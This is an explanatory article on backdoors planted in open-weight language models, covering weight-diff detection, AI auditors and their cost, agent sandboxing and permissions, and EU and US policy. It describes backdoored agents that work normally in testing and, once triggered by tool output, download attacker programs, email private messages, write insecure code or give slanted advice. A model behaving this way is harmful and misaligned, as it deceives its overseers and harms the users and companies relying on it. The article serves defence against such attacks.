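Ordinary fine-tuning makes many small adjustments spread over many weights. A Lazarus edit has to make a handful of neurons overpower everything else the model might have written, which can require large changes to those neurons. Suppose that a layer has 12,000 neurons. Fine-tuning moves each by 1 unit, while an edit moves seven of them by 41 units and leaves the others alone. The overall sizes of the two changes are

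$$
\sqrt{12{,}000 \times 1^2} \approx 110 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{7 \times 41^2} \approx 108
$$

The totals are almost the same, but the largest movement of a single neuron is 41 times greater in the edited model. If the attacker also fine-tuned the model to disguise the edit, those seven neurons would still stand out.

Help Net Security reports that Microsoft recommends this comparison before deployment and after every update. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind Lazarus, told the site that reliable detection requires the original weights. His team's detector worked without them but wrongly flagged nearly a tenth of clean checkpoints.

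The comparison can't find a backdoor that is already in the base model, because the weights that produce it are in both files. It will reveal that a publisher has named the wrong base if nearly every weight differs. Some harmless changes, such as edits that correct a single fact, are also concentrated in a few places, so an unusual neuron justifies investigation but doesn't prove an attack.

Backdoors planted by ordinary fine-tuning are harder to spot this way, because they need not concentrate the change in a few neurons. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, developed a method for finding patterns in such broad changes. It splits the difference between two versions of a layer into separate directions, starting with the strongest:

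$$
W_{\text{modified}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top
$$

Here $u_i$ is a direction in the model's activations, $v_i$ is the input pattern that produces it, and $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the layer along this direction. The strongest directions corresponded to behaviour learned in fine-tuning. In models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, this included a focus on mathematics, emoji and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. A defender who has the base model can monitor these directions while the fine-tuned model runs and flag prompts that activate them unusually strongly, without needing the fine-tuning data.

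*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes two other approaches. One averages the difference between the two models' activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text. The other lists the tokens that fine-tuning most often makes more probable. The paper notes that nobody had compared the weight-based and activation-based methods. Zhong and Raghunathan tested their weight-based method on individual prompts, using models with triggered backdoors. Tests of the activation method used narrowly fine-tuned models without backdoors, and one language model graded another's description of what had changed. These results don't show which method is better at finding a hidden trigger. Methods that use unrelated text could also miss a rule that has little effect until the trigger appears.

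### What platforms do and what AI auditors would cost

According to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Microsoft is developing protections for Foundry, its platform for AI models. They include checking where models came from, admitting only trusted publishers and scanning containers, the software packages that models run in. Microsoft is also developing cryptographic signatures and automatic analysis of model weights. Of these measures, only the weight analysis would look for a backdoor in the weights themselves.

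Microsoft is also trying to establish common practices. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduces a white paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA that offers companies shared terms, evaluations and controls. In November 2026, Microsoft announced an initiative with more than 40 organisations to develop open standards for AI transparency, acknowledging in its press release that existing controls can't show what happens inside a model (Microsoft, 2026). The initiative may eventually help, but for now it is mainly a plan to write standards.

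Zeng and colleagues want public model sites to scan every model they host and show its origin and audit status before anyone downloads it. They also want sites to warn users that a model can pass an audit and still be unsafe. They add that users shouldn't take a model's popularity as evidence of safety.

AI agents could do much of this auditing. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that frontier agents can identify suspicious edits to weights. Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam objected in ITPro that Microsoft had given "no operational detection rates, false-positive rates, or costs" to support using agents this way at company scale. He added that finding experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner can reliably detect an attacker who designs around it.

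The research paper answers part of this objection with laboratory rates for two AI auditors. But the edits all belonged to one family, so Kirkwood's point about adaptive attackers stands. Costs also remain unclear. Each auditor had two hours per checkpoint, so a site with 100,000 checkpoints would need up to

$$
100{,}000 \times 2 = 200{,}000 \text{ hours}
$$

That is about 23 years of continuous work for one agent. A site could run many agents at once but would still have to pay for all those hours. A company that uses three open models would need only six hours of agent time, though it would have to repeat the audit after each update.

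### Limiting what a triggered model can do

Some defences work even if the backdoor is never found. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) distinguishes inspecting a model file from authorising its deployment, and says each addresses a different part of the threat. A company can assume that any model might be backdoored and restrict it accordingly.

The damage from a Lazarus attack depends on what the agent has permission to do. Zeng and colleagues say that OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two widely used open-source agent programs, by default give agents access to a command line, the network and the user's credentials. A triggered agent with this access would give an attacker roughly the same control as logging in as the user.

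A company can give the agent only the files, accounts and tools it needs, and run the agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the code from reaching the rest of the system. It can also restrict outgoing network traffic to approved addresses, so that a command to download the attacker's program fails, and require a person's approval for the most consequential actions. These restrictions don't depend on knowing the trigger, so they apply equally whether it is an odd string, a date or a long conversation.

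The restrictions on an agent's permissions have to stay in place even after a successful trial, because the trial may not include the trigger for a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues describe triggers that appear in the output of a tool, such as the name of a company's live database server. An agent with such a backdoor could work properly for months in a test environment and attack only once it reached the live system.

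Human approval works only if people read what they are approving. Microsoft advises requiring it only for high-impact actions, such as running commands or changing permissions, but a coding agent may run hundreds of commands a day. The person in charge may soon start approving them without reading them.

Combining the restrictions helps. Suppose that network rules block 90 per cent of harmful actions and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of the rest. If the two fail independently, the share that gets through is

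$$
0.10 \times 0.20 = 2\%
$$

The real figure could be much higher, because an action that resembles ordinary work is more likely to pass both checks. Zeng and colleagues also advise companies to log commands, file changes and network calls. These logs can help investigators find out what triggered a theft, though they can't undo it.

### Payloads that these limits do not stop

How well each restriction works depends on the payload:

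| Payload | Narrow permissions | Sandbox | Restricted network | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading and running a program | Limits what the program can reach | Contains the program | Blocks the download, unless it comes from an approved address | Works if the reviewer questions the command |
| Emailing private messages to a stranger | Works if the agent can't write to strangers | Little effect, since the agent needs its email tool | Little effect if the company's own mail service sends the message | Works if the reviewer checks the recipient |
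| Writing subtly insecure code | Little effect | Protects only while the code stays in the sandbox | Little effect | Works only if the reviewer spots the flaw |
| Giving slanted advice | No effect | No effect | No effect | No separate action to approve |

The last two payloads are hard to block because they arrive in the output the user asked for. In *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, a policy paper from the US think tank Institute for Progress, Miyazono imagines a model that becomes "incredibly dovish or simply unreliable" whenever someone mentions a particular city. If a military used the model to interpret events on the battlefield, one mention of the city could bias every later answer without the model having to run a command or contact an outside server.

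A company can guard against insecure code by reviewing and scanning all code before using it, whether a person or a model wrote it. This should catch many familiar flaws, but a subtle one could get through, as human programmers' mistakes do.

Advice is harder to check. The guidance suggests combining several distinct models so that poisoning some of them doesn't determine the result, and a user could similarly ask a second model the same question. This won't work if both models were trained on the same poisoned text or built from the same backdoored base model. Two clean models can also disagree about a politician or a military risk, so disagreement is only a weak sign of a backdoor.

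A model can also leak private information in an ordinary reply, as Wen and colleagues' model did with its system prompt. A company can limit this by keeping secrets out of the model's input, but an assistant often needs some private information to do its job.

### What official bodies ask for

The 2025 guidance is written mainly for organisations that use AI, including defence contractors, US government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It is about data security and mentions tampering with a model's weights only briefly.

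Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data or on "pre-trained components used in training". A company that builds a high-risk system on a downloaded checkpoint may therefore have to consider whether someone poisoned the checkpoint. According to the European Commission's page on Article 15, technical solutions should suit the system's risks and context, and the article doesn't prescribe a scanner or set a detection rate.

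These requirements don't apply until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, which covers regulated products such as medical devices. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that Article 55 separately covers general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. An office email assistant built on a small open model would probably fall under neither article, although a backdoor in it could expose a company's messages.

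Governments also evaluate models themselves, but they don't necessarily search foreign models for backdoors. The jailbreaking results in NIST's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, for example, provide little evidence about whether the models respond to a secret trigger. The US TrojAI programme did address backdoors directly, but it was research into detection methods.

A government checking a foreign open model for backdoors would have the weights but might not have a clean base model to compare them with. It could ask for the training data and internal records but might have no legal power to make a company abroad provide them.
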